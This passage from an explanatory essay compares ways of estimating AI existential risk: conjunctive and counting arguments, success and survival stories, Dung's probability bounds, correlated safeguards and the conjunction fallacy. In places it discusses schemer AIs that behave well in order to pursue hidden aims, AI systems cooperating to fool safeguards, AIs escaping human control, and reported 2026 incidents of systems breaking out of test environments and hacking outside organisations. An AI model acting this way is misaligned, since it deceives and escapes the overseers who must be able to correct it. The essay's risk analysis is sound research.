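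A commenter, titotal, noticed that the list leaves out a premise. A misaligned early AGI would still have to defeat people to cause a catastrophe, and Soares neither states this step nor gives it a probability. If the conditions fail 34% of the time and the AI then wins half the time, the risk is 17% rather than 34%. Bensinger replied that the AI would almost certainly win because human brains are so bad at science and mathematics. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero surpassed some 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. This is evidence that AI can outthink people quickly, but a war or a pandemic involves factories, armies and delays that a board game does not.

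Bensinger also conceded that the argument's structure alone can't establish a high risk. NASA's rocket launches usually succeed, even though many things have to go right at once. If a launch depends on 1,000 parts and each works 99.99% of the time, all will work about 90% of the time. Engineers achieve this by testing parts until they are extremely reliable and by adding backups. Soares's case therefore needs evidence that people will not do the same for AI. He and Bensinger think doing so is much harder for AI because researchers may not get to learn from their failures.

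### Counting the ways things could go badly

Some arguments for high AI risk rely on counting possible outcomes instead of conditions. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes their usual form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then we will probably get an X. Bensinger asks readers to imagine picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve some goal far beyond human ability. He thinks the great majority would kill everyone if carried out, because gathering resources and removing threats help with almost any goal. This count matters only if, as he also claims, current methods of building AI are more like picking a plan at random than like asking a very able group of humans for one.

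In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) tried this kind of reasoning on a question whose answer we know. They were replying to Carlsmith, who had considered whether training might produce a *schemer*, an AI that behaves well so it can pursue its own aims later. Many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while a non-scheming AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, so there are, in a sense, more possible schemers.

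Belrose and Pope made the same argument about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to assign an answer to every pair has more than 430 million digits, even if we count only those that get all 992 training problems right. Almost all of these assignments give wrong answers to the remaining problems, so by a counting argument, we should expect the network to fail on them, but in practice such networks learn to add.

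We know the bad solutions exist because other researchers have deliberately trained networks to do perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids these solutions even when they are nearby. Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, so someone who divides the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't" can give anything a 50% chance.

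Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he put more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument. He argued that there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think training will prevent it. Belrose and Pope answered that people could once have said the same about networks failing on new examples, and would have been wrong. But engineers spent decades finding methods that work on new examples, and they could easily see when a network failed, whereas a schemer would try to look like a success. The addition example therefore shows that the number of ways to fail is weak evidence on its own, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

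*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* identifies a related mistake in a different MIRI essay. Suppose you are about to meet someone and wonder how many children they have. You reason that the number is a non-negative 32-bit integer, and nearly all such integers are above one million, so you expect them to have more than a million children. The mistake is replacing what you know (this is a number of children) with something vaguer that follows from it (this is an integer). You wanted P(A | X) but worked out P(A | Y), where X implies Y.

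The essay's critic thinks MIRI does this with goals. An AI that builds football stadiums, for example, has to handle unreliable suppliers and difficult planning negotiations, so it pursues goals. Nothing in that work requires it to eliminate people who could threaten it. Systems that pursue goals often benefit from eliminating threats, but this seems to imply that the stadium builder will try to eliminate such people only if we forget what kind of system it is.

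Some commenters replied that stadiums are too easy an example. People already know how to build them and can check the result, which would not be true of eliminating all disease. An AI told to maximise a stadium's income indefinitely would also have more reason to seek power than one that stops when the building is finished. Another commenter gave a formula for how special the safe systems would have to be:

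P(X | Y) ≤ P(not-A | Y) / P(not-A | X)

Here X means that an AI does useful long-term work, Y that it pursues goals, and A that it is dangerous. If only 1% of goal-pursuing systems are safe, but 50% of those doing useful long-term work are, then the useful ones can make up at most 2% of goal-pursuing systems. The commenter thought such a small share implausible, because long-term work is the standard example of pursuing a goal. The critic answered that the share could easily be that small, because agents doing any particular kind of useful work are a tiny fraction of all imaginable agents.

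The formula is correct, but it can't settle the dispute because nobody has said how to measure the class of all imaginable agents. Evidence about real systems is more useful. The critic observed that AI coding systems sometimes cheated on tests but, in the critic's experience, never tried to talk users into setting easier tasks, as a system determined to pass at any cost might. More recent evidence is less reassuring. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, the host Kevin Frazier described incidents in July in which systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, against their developers' intentions, broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. Neither observation supports a probability of 90%, but both provide some evidence about which goals training produces, which counting imaginable agents can't do.

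Yudkowsky also uses a form of counting to argue that uncertainty should not make people more hopeful. Nobody has a 50% chance of winning the lottery just because they will either win or lose, and he thinks a future with humans in it is a similarly small target. In an exchange that Bensinger quotes, Aryeh Englander objected that the target might not be small. Someone who gives 70% weight to a theory in which ruin is 95% likely, and 30% to theories in which it is 10% likely, should put the risk at about 70%. Yudkowsky replied that there would be optimists even in a doomed world, so he shouldn't become more hopeful just because they exist. That is a good reason not to treat the existence of optimists as evidence, but their arguments could still be right.

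### What written success stories assume

Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues noticed in 2022 that people had published many AI failure stories but far fewer success stories. In *What success looks like*, they sketched six ways the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform society could go well, and gave reasons to doubt each.

| Story | What it assumes | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | AI systems come to understand human values and don't seek power | One exception could be disastrous |
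| Many safeguards work together | At least one safeguard catches each dangerous failure | AI systems could outgrow the safeguards or cooperate to fool them |
| An accident leads to regulation | After an AI causes a market crash, governments restrict the technology | AI may be too useful for governments to restrict effectively |
| Alignment by chance | The first system happens to do what its operators intend, and they stop others from deploying unsafe ones | This needs both luck and a good strategy |
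| The US and China cooperate | All the major powers accept costly limits and restrain everyone else | A country could break the agreement |
| One national project wins | A government gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety | A large lead is unlikely, and the winner might misuse it |

In the third story, a recession eliminates hundreds of millions of jobs, so even a success may include a disaster. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered this story somewhat unlikely, but more likely than the first two. They gave no probabilities, and doubting each story does not imply that all six will probably fail. If the stories were mutually exclusive and each had a 10% chance, there would be a 60% chance that one of them happened. Some overlap, though, since an accident could also lead the US and China to cooperate.

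In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky estimated a greater than 10% chance that humanity could avoid an AI takeover mostly by luck, without major growth in AI safety research or any surprising discovery. His story assumes that AI systems at roughly human level turn out to be fairly easy to align, perhaps with basic precautions such as using some AIs to look for faults in others. The aligned systems then greatly outnumber the misaligned ones. They help people find a lasting solution, or produce evidence of danger that convinces governments to agree to strict controls.

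Karnofsky admitted that it is easy to name ways this could fail, and discussed three objections. AI might go far beyond human level before anyone can use human-level systems for safety work. Human-level systems might already have dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe despite being outnumbered. He considered each less than 50% likely. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them were wrong would be at least 12.5%. Karnofsky did not do this calculation, and it leaves out other things that could go wrong, but it shows how three objections can together make a story unlikely even when each is probably mistaken.

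One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened. In 2023 the most capable models learned mainly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its results. He saw this as favourable but guessed that it would change, and developers have since used much more reinforcement learning.

The most detailed success story is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes the United States will make good choices. In the story, other countries act in their own interests and cheat if they can gain by it.

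The two governments begin by locating the world's AI chips. By the plan's estimate, they can find 98.5% of them. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect the other's work. In the mid-2030s, they pause development once AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They keep these systems in guarded buildings, have other AIs watch them, and set them to work on alignment. By about 2040, if the alignment work has succeeded, governments give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy.

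Much of the plan addresses ways it could fail. China might hide the remaining 1.5% of the chips, but by the plan's calculations it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. If the agreement collapsed after both countries had built many more data centres, they could race faster than before. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much computing power might make research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would speed it up about tenfold. The plan therefore includes a way to destroy the new data centres if the agreement fails.

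Readers quickly raised more objections to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In one discussion, a commenter argued that researchers might discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted governments to stop them from publishing such work. A co-author of the plan replied that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter asked what would then stop either government from secretly using such a discovery. A reader of the project's own announcement asked why a frightened government wouldn't just take over the AI companies. None of these objections shows that the plan would fail, but each gives its authors more to explain.

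People also disagree about whether its result would be good. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles in size every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Some readers would call that a success and others a disaster, even with generous benefits. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to people who thought tracking chips sounded "Orwellian", a reaction much like the ones Karnofsky describes.

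The largest assumption is that governments will adopt the plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a stricter agreement and states that the political will for it does not yet exist. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending a good plan to people who will probably ignore it. He now thinks the story should include serious American regulation before any deal with China, because a deal would be more likely if America had already begun to regulate itself.

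An estimate of risk depends as much on the chance that governments adopt the plan as on the chance that it works. If governments have a 10% chance of adopting it and it would then work 70% of the time, the plan adds at most 7 percentage points to the probability of success. It adds less if humanity would have succeeded anyway in some of those cases. A very convincing plan can therefore make success look much more likely than it is. A reader who doubts the plan because it has many steps can instead underestimate the chance of success, because *Plan A* is only one route.

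### Successes that need no plan

Humanity might also come through without a grand plan, as companies, courts and governments deal with one problem after another. Kokotajlo, who is skeptical of this idea, told Lawfare that people who expect to muddle through should say how, and suggested that AI 2027 might be what muddling through looks like. His demand is fair to make of someone advising a government, but it is a less fair test of how likely a good outcome is, because many things turn out well without anyone planning them or being able to explain them afterwards.

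Karnofsky makes a similar point in *Success without dignity*. He thinks most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close, and expects the response to AI to be full of silly decisions and faulty safeguards. Faulty safeguards may still work, as a mosquito net with holes may still prevent malaria. One of his examples of success is that, for "whatever reasons", there have been no nuclear explosions since 1945 other than tests. In 1946, it would have been very hard to write a convincing month-by-month account of the next eighty years without a nuclear war. But this is one example, chosen because it went well, and it may owe a lot to luck.

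We might expect few stories of this kind, because a planner has little use for a success that requires no action, and a story made up of small adjustments by insurers, judges and employers has no obvious turning point. Still, some undramatic futures have been published. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, investors lose interest in ever-larger AI projects and change comes gradually. But AI progress slows before society has to adapt to anything much more powerful, so the scenario doesn't address the hardest question. *What Success Might Look Like* describes people who remain in control of an economy full of superintelligences, but deliberately does not explain how they got there. The second story by Hobbhahn and colleagues comes closer, since its safeguards improve as AI does, but it is only a few paragraphs long, compared with about 50 pages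 for AI 2027.

A month-by-month account of gradual adaptation, written with as much care as AI 2027, would help to show whether the idea is neglected or fails once the details are worked out. Until then, the lack of such an account matters most to people who, like Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, estimate the risk from the ways humanity might survive. If they overlook gradual adaptation, their estimate will be too high. Bostrom's direct method avoids this problem because it doesn't need a list of successes.

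## What an incomplete list can show about the total risk

An estimate built from success stories is too high if it overlooks ways humanity could survive, and one built from failure stories is too low if it overlooks ways AI could go wrong. Because we know whether an omission raises or lowers the estimate, we can learn something about the total risk even from an incomplete list. Philosophers worked this out while debating *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the probability of doom by asking how humanity might avoid it.

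### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first premise is false in the two "plateau" stories, and the second is false in the other two.

| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty, in the authors' view |
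|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and money and talent keep arriving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful | Whoever keeps going while others stop gains an advantage |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | AI systems and people would compete for resources and control |
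| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity | Every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a human operator |

Alignment in these stories requires less than a good future. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would count as aligned.

The paper also defines doom broadly. The definition covers extinction, a drastic fall in the human population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover the loss of political control alone, so a world governed by AI systems counts as survival if people still run their private lives.

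Their horizon is a few thousand years, which is long enough for very small risks to accumulate. If the risk were 0.01% a year and the years were independent, the risk over 3,000 years would be about 26%. This is one reason they doubt oversight, which would have to keep working through every new generation of AI. Because the horizon is so long, their results are not comparable with estimates for this century.

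To calculate the probability of doom, they multiply four chances of failure, each of which assumes that the earlier stories have already failed:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau) × P(oversight fails | no plateau and no alignment)

The paper compares this to tossing up to four biased coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails. The result depends heavily on the biases, as the paper shows with five imaginary people who assign different biases to the coins. The middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

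| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Over four stories, their probabilities of doom therefore differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the strong optimist and 34.4% for the pessimist, a factor of only about three.

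### Moving the burden of proof

The paper starts with survival because the natural response to a failure story is to call it speculative, and a sceptic can do this without defending any view of the future. If the discussion starts with survival, sceptics have to say which survival stories they expect to come true and why. Those stories may turn out to be just as speculative.

They illustrate this with someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance. Extremely powerful AI arrives in the other 20% of cases. To keep the risk of doom below 5%, this person must believe that alignment or oversight would succeed in more than 75% of those cases. The calculation is a useful check on anyone who dismisses the risk, but it only shows how much confidence a low estimate requires. Some people have that confidence, and whether it is justified depends on the evidence about alignment and oversight.

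Someone whose probabilities are coherent should arrive at the same risk whether asked how likely a catastrophe is or how likely it is to be avoided. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one kind of catastrophe into six premises, then restated the argument as a series of ways it might not happen. He got about 5% for catastrophe and 95% for avoiding it. His example shows that the arithmetic gives the same risk either way when both versions cover the same possibilities. It doesn't test whether the wording affects people's estimates, because he deliberately made the numbers consistent.

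If we count only failure stories and subtract their probability from one, we treat every unlisted future as survival, whereas counting only survival stories treats those same futures as doom. Shifting the burden of proof therefore changes how we count unlisted futures without any evidence about how they would end. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, a reply to the paper, Dung (2025) holds that neither side may treat its own view as true by default.

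### An upper bound and a lower bound

Dung's main example of a missing survival story is a *multipolar* world, with many superhuman AI systems. These systems keep growing more powerful, so there is no plateau. Many have goals that conflict with ours, and some have escaped all human control, so neither alignment nor ordinary oversight explains humanity's survival. Humanity survives because the other systems would resist any system that tried to take over. Dung compares this to the present, in which no single person can kill everyone and large groups who wanted to would find it hard to cooperate.

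Cappelen and colleagues mentioned multipolar worlds, but counted them as an extreme case of oversight, along with rescue by God or aliens. Dung replied that their arguments against oversight don't obviously apply to a multipolar world. A reader who relies on those arguments could therefore assign oversight too low a probability.

Missing survival stories make the survival-story method overestimate the probability of doom, and missing failure stories make the usual method underestimate it. Dung concluded that the first method gives an upper bound and the second a lower bound, and that people should use both.

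The upper bound follows from what a survival story is. If each listed story really does rule out doom, then doom can happen only in futures where every one of them fails. Some of those futures may still turn out well for reasons nobody listed, so doom is at most as likely as the failure of the whole list. For the lower bound, every listed failure story ends in doom, so doom is at least as likely as the chance that one or more of them happens. Together these give

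P(at least one listed failure story) ≤ P(doom) ≤ P(every listed survival story fails)

If the failure stories have a combined probability of 10% and the survival stories 60%, the risk of doom is between 10% and 40%. The 30-point gap is the probability of the futures on neither list. Adding a failure story raises the lower bound and adding a survival story lowers the upper one, so the range narrows as people think of more possibilities. Dung hoped this would encourage people to examine many more scenarios in concrete detail.

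A single branch of possible outcomes can also give a lower bound on the total risk. Sienicki and Sienicki separate existential outcomes that follow a specified AI catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual change in institutions that permanently removes people's ability to direct their own future. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance, and 30% of such catastrophes would have existential consequences, the first branch contributes 3 percentage points. The total is at least 3%, because the other branch can't have a negative probability. The two steps don't have to be independent, because the 30% already assumes that the catastrophe has happened.

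Carlsmith's estimate is also a lower bound. His six premises begin with the feasibility of advanced AI that plans and understands power, include its use despite misalignment, and end with the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. He put the chance that all six would hold by 2070 at about 5%. He noted that such a catastrophe could occur even if some of the premises were false, and would have added one or two percentage points for that. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

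Carlsmith multiplies a chain of conditional probabilities and gets a lower bound on the total risk, because his premises are together sufficient for a catastrophe, which could also happen in other ways. Cappelen and colleagues use the same method but get an upper bound, because doom requires all four survival stories to fail, and even then something else might still save humanity.

This is a problem for the survival-story paper's main conclusion that the risk is significant, "at least 5%", because an upper bound can't establish a minimum. If the moderate optimist's 6.25% is an upper bound, the risk could be 6%, 1% or almost nothing. To support its conclusion, the paper also needs to show that it has left out very little.

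### Why "something else" does not complete the list

The obvious remedy is to add a fifth story that covers every other way of surviving. The original paper suggested this but left it to the reader. Dung argued that it would not help, because a possibility affects an estimate only if the estimator has considered it. Widening the definition of oversight to include multipolar worlds doesn't change the estimate of a reader who never thinks about such worlds when judging oversight. Nobody can sensibly judge the probability of a collection of stories without some idea of what is in it.

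The same difficulty affects failure lists constructed to cover every possibility. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans into five pathways, according to who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or no one. Like Herrington's tree, the list has no gaps, but people still have to remember to allow for accidents they haven't imagined.

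Kaplan and Garrick estimated a catch-all for nuclear reactors, so Dung's claim that nobody can estimate one is too strong as a general rule. But nobody has a comparable record for surviving superintelligence.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how arbitrary the number then becomes. Suppose we start with the moderate optimist's 6.25% and, for lack of any information, give "other survival stories" a 50% chance. The risk of doom halves to about 3.1%. If we then learn that this category contains four separate stories, and give each a 50% chance, the risk falls eightfold to about 0.4%, even though we have learned nothing about whether any of the four would work.

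Grossi relates this to economists' distinction between *risk*, where the odds are known, and *uncertainty*, where they are not. On his view, nobody can give the catch-all a number or even a range, so probably nobody can give one for doom either. This goes too far, because a catch-all can only reduce the estimate. If the other four judgments are right, the risk of doom is between zero and 6.25%, whatever the catch-all contains. Grossi's argument does rule out deriving a single figure, or a lower limit, from survival stories alone.

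Another reply to him is that, in practice, people have to decide using rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who raised concerns about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Having to decide is a good reason to make an estimate, but not to trust any particular one. Giving the estimate as a range can at least show how uncertain it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that people dispute both the structure of AI catastrophe scenarios and the numbers that go into them, and that existing analyses usually convey this through narrative instead of explicit probabilities.

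In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed that in principle their method gives only an upper bound on the probability of doom, and accepted multipolar worlds as a fifth survival story. They doubted that adding this story would make doom much less likely. In their simplest model, a mixed population of aligned and misaligned AI systems bargains over resources. If a fifth of the systems were aligned, humanity would survive with about a fifth of the resources, whereas with a single dominant AI it would have only a one-in-five chance of surviving. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their abilities.

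They also doubted that they had missed much else. They gave the example of estimating the chance that a friend will come to your party. You list the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. Your estimate is strictly an upper bound, because he might stay away for some other reason. In practice that would be strange, so the estimate is fairly reliable.

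The analogy works because hosts know a lot about why guests stay away, but nobody has watched a civilisation survive superintelligence. People who have thought about it also seem to expect surprises. In the 2021 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, researchers gave "other scenarios" a higher median share than any named failure scenario. Traders consider the corresponding question about success in Manifold's play-money prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. In one snapshot, they gave 16% to "something wonderful" that none of the listed options described well, and only 1% to an equilibrium among many competing AIs.

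The market therefore supports both sides to some extent. Its traders gave little weight to Dung's example, but they considered an unlisted success more likely than a host would consider an unlisted excuse. The market is weak evidence, because an "okay" outcome there must achieve at least 20% of the best attainable value, which is far more than survival requires. We can still apply such a share to the pessimist, whose four stories give a 34.4% chance of survival. If those stories accounted for only 84% of the total chance of survival, that total would be about 41%, and the risk of doom would fall from 66% to 59%. That would be a real correction, but doom would still be more likely than survival.

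### Safeguards that fail together

Each probability in the survival-story formula is conditional on the earlier stories having failed, so the formula doesn't assume that the four stories are independent. But people may not account for those earlier failures when they choose the numbers, and Grossi's other main objection concerns this mistake.

He noticed that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if some of it is aligned. Once alignment has failed, that method is gone. If half of oversight's original 50% chance came from methods that need aligned AI, only 25% is left, and oversight fails 75% of the time. The moderate optimist's risk becomes

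0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

which is half as much again as 6.25%. Grossi then treats a successful ban as a crude form of oversight too. Dividing the 50% equally among methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban and methods that need neither leaves about 17%, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

These figures depend on the principle of indifference, which Grossi admits is controversial, and dividing the methods differently would change them. Even without that principle, if three safeguards have failed, the fourth is probably at risk of failing too, and someone who writes 50% in every row may have forgotten this.

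Correlation can matter much more when there are many safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one. They also checked seven real alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions would make several techniques fail at once, although the techniques differed a good deal. Their analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real failures would coincide.

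A safeguard that fails can also damage the next one. Grossi imagines that an AI accident leads to an attempted ban, and researchers lose their funding. Powerful AI still arrives, though more slowly and mostly by improving itself. By then, the people who might have overseen it have fallen behind. He suggests that something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that could have produced safer reactors.

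The formula can accommodate this, but only if the person using it separates two cases that "no cultural plateau" covers, one where nobody tried a ban and one where an attempt failed. If oversight would work 50% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, and the two cases are equally likely, the right overall figure is 40%. Someone deciding whether to attempt a ban needs the two figures separately. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, suggesting that the most useful number for choosing a strategy may be the probability of doom if people adopt that strategy.

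### When the bounds fail

Both bounds are theorems about the true probabilities of the listed stories. Leaving stories off the list makes a bound less informative, but misjudging the probabilities of those on it, including by misjudging a long chain of premises, can make the bound false. The person who judged three failure stories at 6, 5 and 4%, when the true total risk was 13%, would have announced a "lower bound" of 15%. Someone who is too hopeful about alignment will announce an upper bound that is too low.

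Adding up the probabilities of overlapping stories can also make a bound wrong. Two independent failure stories with a 30% chance each sum to 60%, but the chance that at least one happens is only 51%. Dung therefore specifies that each failure story should count only in the cases where the earlier ones have not happened. The second story then adds 30% of the remaining 70%, or 21 percentage points, for a total of 51%. Similarly, counting overlapping survival stories in full overstates the chance of survival and makes the upper bound on risk too low.

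The upper bound also fails if a survival story can end in doom. In another commentary on the paper, Vredenburgh compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, in which the system gradually loses resilience until a shock brings it down, without any single bank being the cause. Widespread use of fairly ordinary AI could weaken politics, the economy and the military in the same way, and a technical plateau would not necessarily prevent that. If a plateau had a 50% chance and 5% of plateau futures ended in doom, the moderate optimist's upper bound would have to rise by 2.5 percentage points, to 8.75%.

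The reply was that AI able to cause extinction, even over hundreds of years, is too powerful to count as a technical plateau under the paper's definition. This keeps the upper bound valid, but it makes a plateau less likely than the name suggests, so readers who picture AI progress levelling off will give it too much probability. Vredenburgh also argued that doom should include a future in which everyone's life is barely worth living. The reply acknowledged that the paper's definition leaves this out. Anyone who includes it needs a new upper bound, because the old one covers fewer outcomes.

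Sometimes the two bounds contradict each other, and Dung proposed using this as a test. Consider someone who gives a takeover by misaligned AI a 20% chance of destroying humanity. If that doesn't happen, they think there is a 15% chance that terrorists will do it with AI's help. Their lower bound is

20% + (80% × 15%) = 32%

The same person, using the same definition of doom and the same horizon, then considers the four survival stories and gives each a 30% chance if the earlier ones fail. Their upper bound is

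0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

This person has given 32% to listed failures and 76% to listed survivals, which adds up to 108% even without any unlisted futures. The first estimate implies a risk of at least 32% and the second a risk of at most 24%, so at least one of them must be wrong. The person may have overestimated the probability of the listed failures, the listed survivals, or both.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If the same person lowered the combined probability of the two failure stories to 5%, the bounds would no longer conflict, but the true risk could still be 40%. The test detects estimates that are too high for both success and failure, but not estimates that are too optimistic on both lists or too pessimistic on both.

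Published estimates can rarely be tested cleanly in this way, because their definitions of doom differ. Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% is above the moderate optimist's upper bound of 6.25%, even though it covers only the years to 2070 and the upper bound covers thousands of years. But Carlsmith's estimate is for the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, which may include worlds where AI governs and people keep their personal autonomy. Cappelen and colleagues count those worlds as survival. The moderate optimist is also an invented character, so the two figures don't show one person contradicting themselves. A reader who finds both figures reasonable would still need to choose one definition of doom and check whether they conflict under it.

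## How detail and long chains distort the probability of a story

Upper and lower bounds on the total risk are only as reliable as the probabilities people give to the listed stories. When people judge a detailed story as a whole, its details can make it seem more likely than a vaguer account of the same outcome, but breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities can give an answer that is far too low.

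### The conjunction error

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. Every future in which an AI steals money and then kills everyone is also a future in which an AI kills everyone, so

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

whatever A and B are. People who judge the longer story to be more probable make the *conjunction error*, also called the conjunction fallacy.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) gave the best-known example in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

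In an experiment from the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the suspension with an invasion. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect ordinary averages.) In a similar pair of questions, the forecasters' estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

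In both pairs, the extra detail supplied a cause. An invasion explains why two nuclear powers would suddenly break off relations, which would otherwise be hard to understand. A failure story with a stolen AI, a race and a secret bioweapon likewise supplies a cause for extinction.

But no forecaster saw both versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and the difference doesn't show which group was further from the truth. Those who read the longer version may have been swayed by a good story. Or those who read the shorter one may have failed to think of a plausible cause and answered too low, in which case the detail corrected an oversight. Similarly, someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 2%, and then reads a failure story and gives that story alone 5%, can't tell from the two numbers which is further off. At least one has to change, but either lowering the story to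 2% or raising the total to 5% would make them consistent.

Critics have blamed the wording for part of the effect. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, and that people who choose the feminist bank teller may be giving a sensible answer to a different question. A reader who sees both options might also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had also found that wording matters. They asked people to estimate what share of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what share were over 55 and had had a heart attack. When asked for percentages, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group.

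Hertwig and Kahneman later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and in 2001 reported that asking for numbers of people did not reliably remove the error. In *On the Reality of the Conjunction Fallacy*, Sides and colleagues (2002) avoided the word "probability" by asking people to choose bets. One bet paid out if teenage smoking in Texas fell by a certain amount, and another paid out only if it fell by that amount and the state also raised its cigarette tax. Many people still preferred bets of the second kind, which can never win when the simpler bet loses. The wording objection also has less force against the Istanbul experiment, because forecasters who read the short version did not see the longer one, which might have suggested that the short version meant "without an invasion".

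### Extinction with and without loss of control

AI researchers have answered similar questions about extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on surveys run by the research group AI Impacts. The surveys gave random groups of researchers different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this. Another asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The third added a time limit to the general version.

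| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers in 2023 | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists could also cause it with an AI that obeys them perfectly. The probability of extinction from loss of control therefore can't be higher than the probability from all causes, yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. The smaller 2022 survey, with 149 and 162 answers to the two questions, had the same medians.

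Rounding exaggerates this gap. People tend to give round answers such as 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. The share who did so differed by only four percentage points between the two groups, but that doubled the median. If the groups held the same views, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The 2022 result makes chance a less likely explanation, but its samples were small.

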